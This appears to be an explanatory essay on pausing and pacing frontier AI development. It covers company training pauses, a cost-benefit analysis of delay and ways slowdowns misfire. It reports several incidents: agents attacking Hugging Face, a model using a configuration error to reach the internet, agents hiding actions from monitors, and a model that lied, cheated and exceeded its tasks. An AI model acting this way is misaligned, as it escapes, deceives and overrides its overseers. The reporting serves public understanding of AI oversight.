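|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on new models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | New safety and security requirements |
| Anthropic's riskier reinforcement-learning tasks | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August | A new monitoring system |
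| Training of OpenAI's most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Repairs to flaws found by agents trying to escape |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still under way in early December |

The first pause came after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" to research, and estimates that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI later confirmed the large run had restarted. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says most of the company's reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August.

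OpenAI paused advanced AI training in September after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, the company then had teams of agents try to break out, fixed the flaws they found, and cut off internet access. In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

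OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model had tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026), so customers waited two to seven weeks longer than planned. GPT-6.2 Astra was also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026).

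Anthropic's latest delay is different because no incident prompted it. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted time to improve the next model's security and alignment. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

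*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much each measure would delay two of the AI Futures Project's milestones.

| Measure | Superhuman AI Researcher | Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. The waits would postpone them for longer because they interrupt the loop in which each model helps to build the next. These estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the waits apply throughout the period of rapid progress. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström,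 2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

The pauses changed the timing of some releases and led to real improvements in security, but there is little sign that they changed when superintelligence would arrive. METR estimates that Anthropic's models improved almost twice as fast as before during the year that included the company's summer pause.

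### The case against slowing down

Some opponents of slowing AI development distrust whoever would control the slowdown. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would regulate it. He also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. There is a precedent in Canada, which banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for it. Amodei would apply his rules only to the leading companies, so small firms would be exempt until they grew large enough to compete.

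Others emphasise the harm a delay would do. Amodei partly agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he still rejects stopping the development of AI as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first. Lifland disagrees and wants an immediate pause in AI research, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

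Rivals may not stop either. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it didn't know whether other companies followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). China has called the talk of pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, so American enthusiasm for a slowdown may not make a treaty easier to reach.

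The fear that China would overtake the United States during a short American slowdown is probably exaggerated. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the American lead but not eliminate it. This argument supports a delay of months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks safety requires.

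### Speeding up, delaying or shaping deployment

A funder or government can speed up a defence, delay a threat, or control how people use the threat once it exists. Suppose a defence is expected in six years and the threat it protects against is expected in five. During the unprotected year there is a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost $100 billion, so the expected loss is $10 billion. The table compares some ways of dealing with that year, using invented costs.

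| Action | Cost | Expected loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the defence's factories before trials end, with a 60% chance of saving a year | $3 billion | $6 billion | $3 billion |
| Delay the threat a year, with one developer that is 90% likely to comply | $5 billion | $9 billion | $4 billion |
| Delay the threat a year, with five such developers | $5 billion | $5.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
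| Allow only vetted users for a year, cutting the chance of disaster to 4% | $1 billion | $6 billion | $5 billion |

The delay has a large downside because people also lose a year of the technology's benefits. With five developers, it works only if all of them comply, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%. Delay is therefore better than acceleration when one company controls the technology, but worse when five do. Restricting users looks best here, but it becomes almost worthless if somebody publishes a copy that anyone can run.

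Combining measures yields less than the sum of their separate benefits. If a funder has already paid for early factories, adding the five-developer delay avoids only another $2.4 billion, less than half of what the delay costs. Six months from each measure would also close the gap, and might be cheaper if the first months are the easiest to gain.

The table leaves out one large advantage of delay. Delay gives every other late defence an extra year, including defences against dangers that nobody has identified, while building factories early helps only one defence. But an accelerated defence may be useful even if the threat never appears. Cleaner air, for example, would also prevent ordinary flu.

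### How these efforts misfire

A pause can stop the visible work while the important work continues, as Lifland's estimate for the pretraining delay suggests. Outsiders would notice if a company's capability scores kept climbing at the old rate. OpenAI has promised to publish one such score, which measures how well its models predict text.

Progress may also rebound after a pause. If companies keep buying chips during the pause, they can start much larger training runs when it ends, so the pause may delay progress only a little. The signs of a rebound would be steady chip purchases during the pause and unusually fast gains afterwards.

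Restricting work in one place can also move it elsewhere. When the US government restricted funding for research on embryonic stem cells, private funding continued and some states paid to keep scientists from leaving. An AI slowdown in one country could similarly send researchers and customers to less careful developers. The shift would be visible in hiring records and market shares within months.

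A defence can also provoke the attack it was meant to prevent, as a missile shield might. The warning signs would be rivals building more warheads or putting their forces on higher alert.

Tools for AI safety are the hardest case, because a tool that makes AI more obedient usually makes it more useful too. In 2017 Paul Christiano and others showed how to train AI using human judgements of its behaviour, partly to help make advanced AI safe. OpenAI later used the approach to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market, and the investment that followed sped up the field. Christiano has argued that the research was still worthwhile. Amodei concedes that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example has a similar problem, because "being ahead also accelerates the field".

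This problem will be worse for automated safety research, because an agent that can design and run safety experiments can also do much of the work of experiments that make AI more capable. A company could detect the problem by recording which teams use each tool and how much computing power they use to run it. If most of the use comes from teams building more capable models, a funder who paid for the tool as a defence has probably made the threat arrive sooner.
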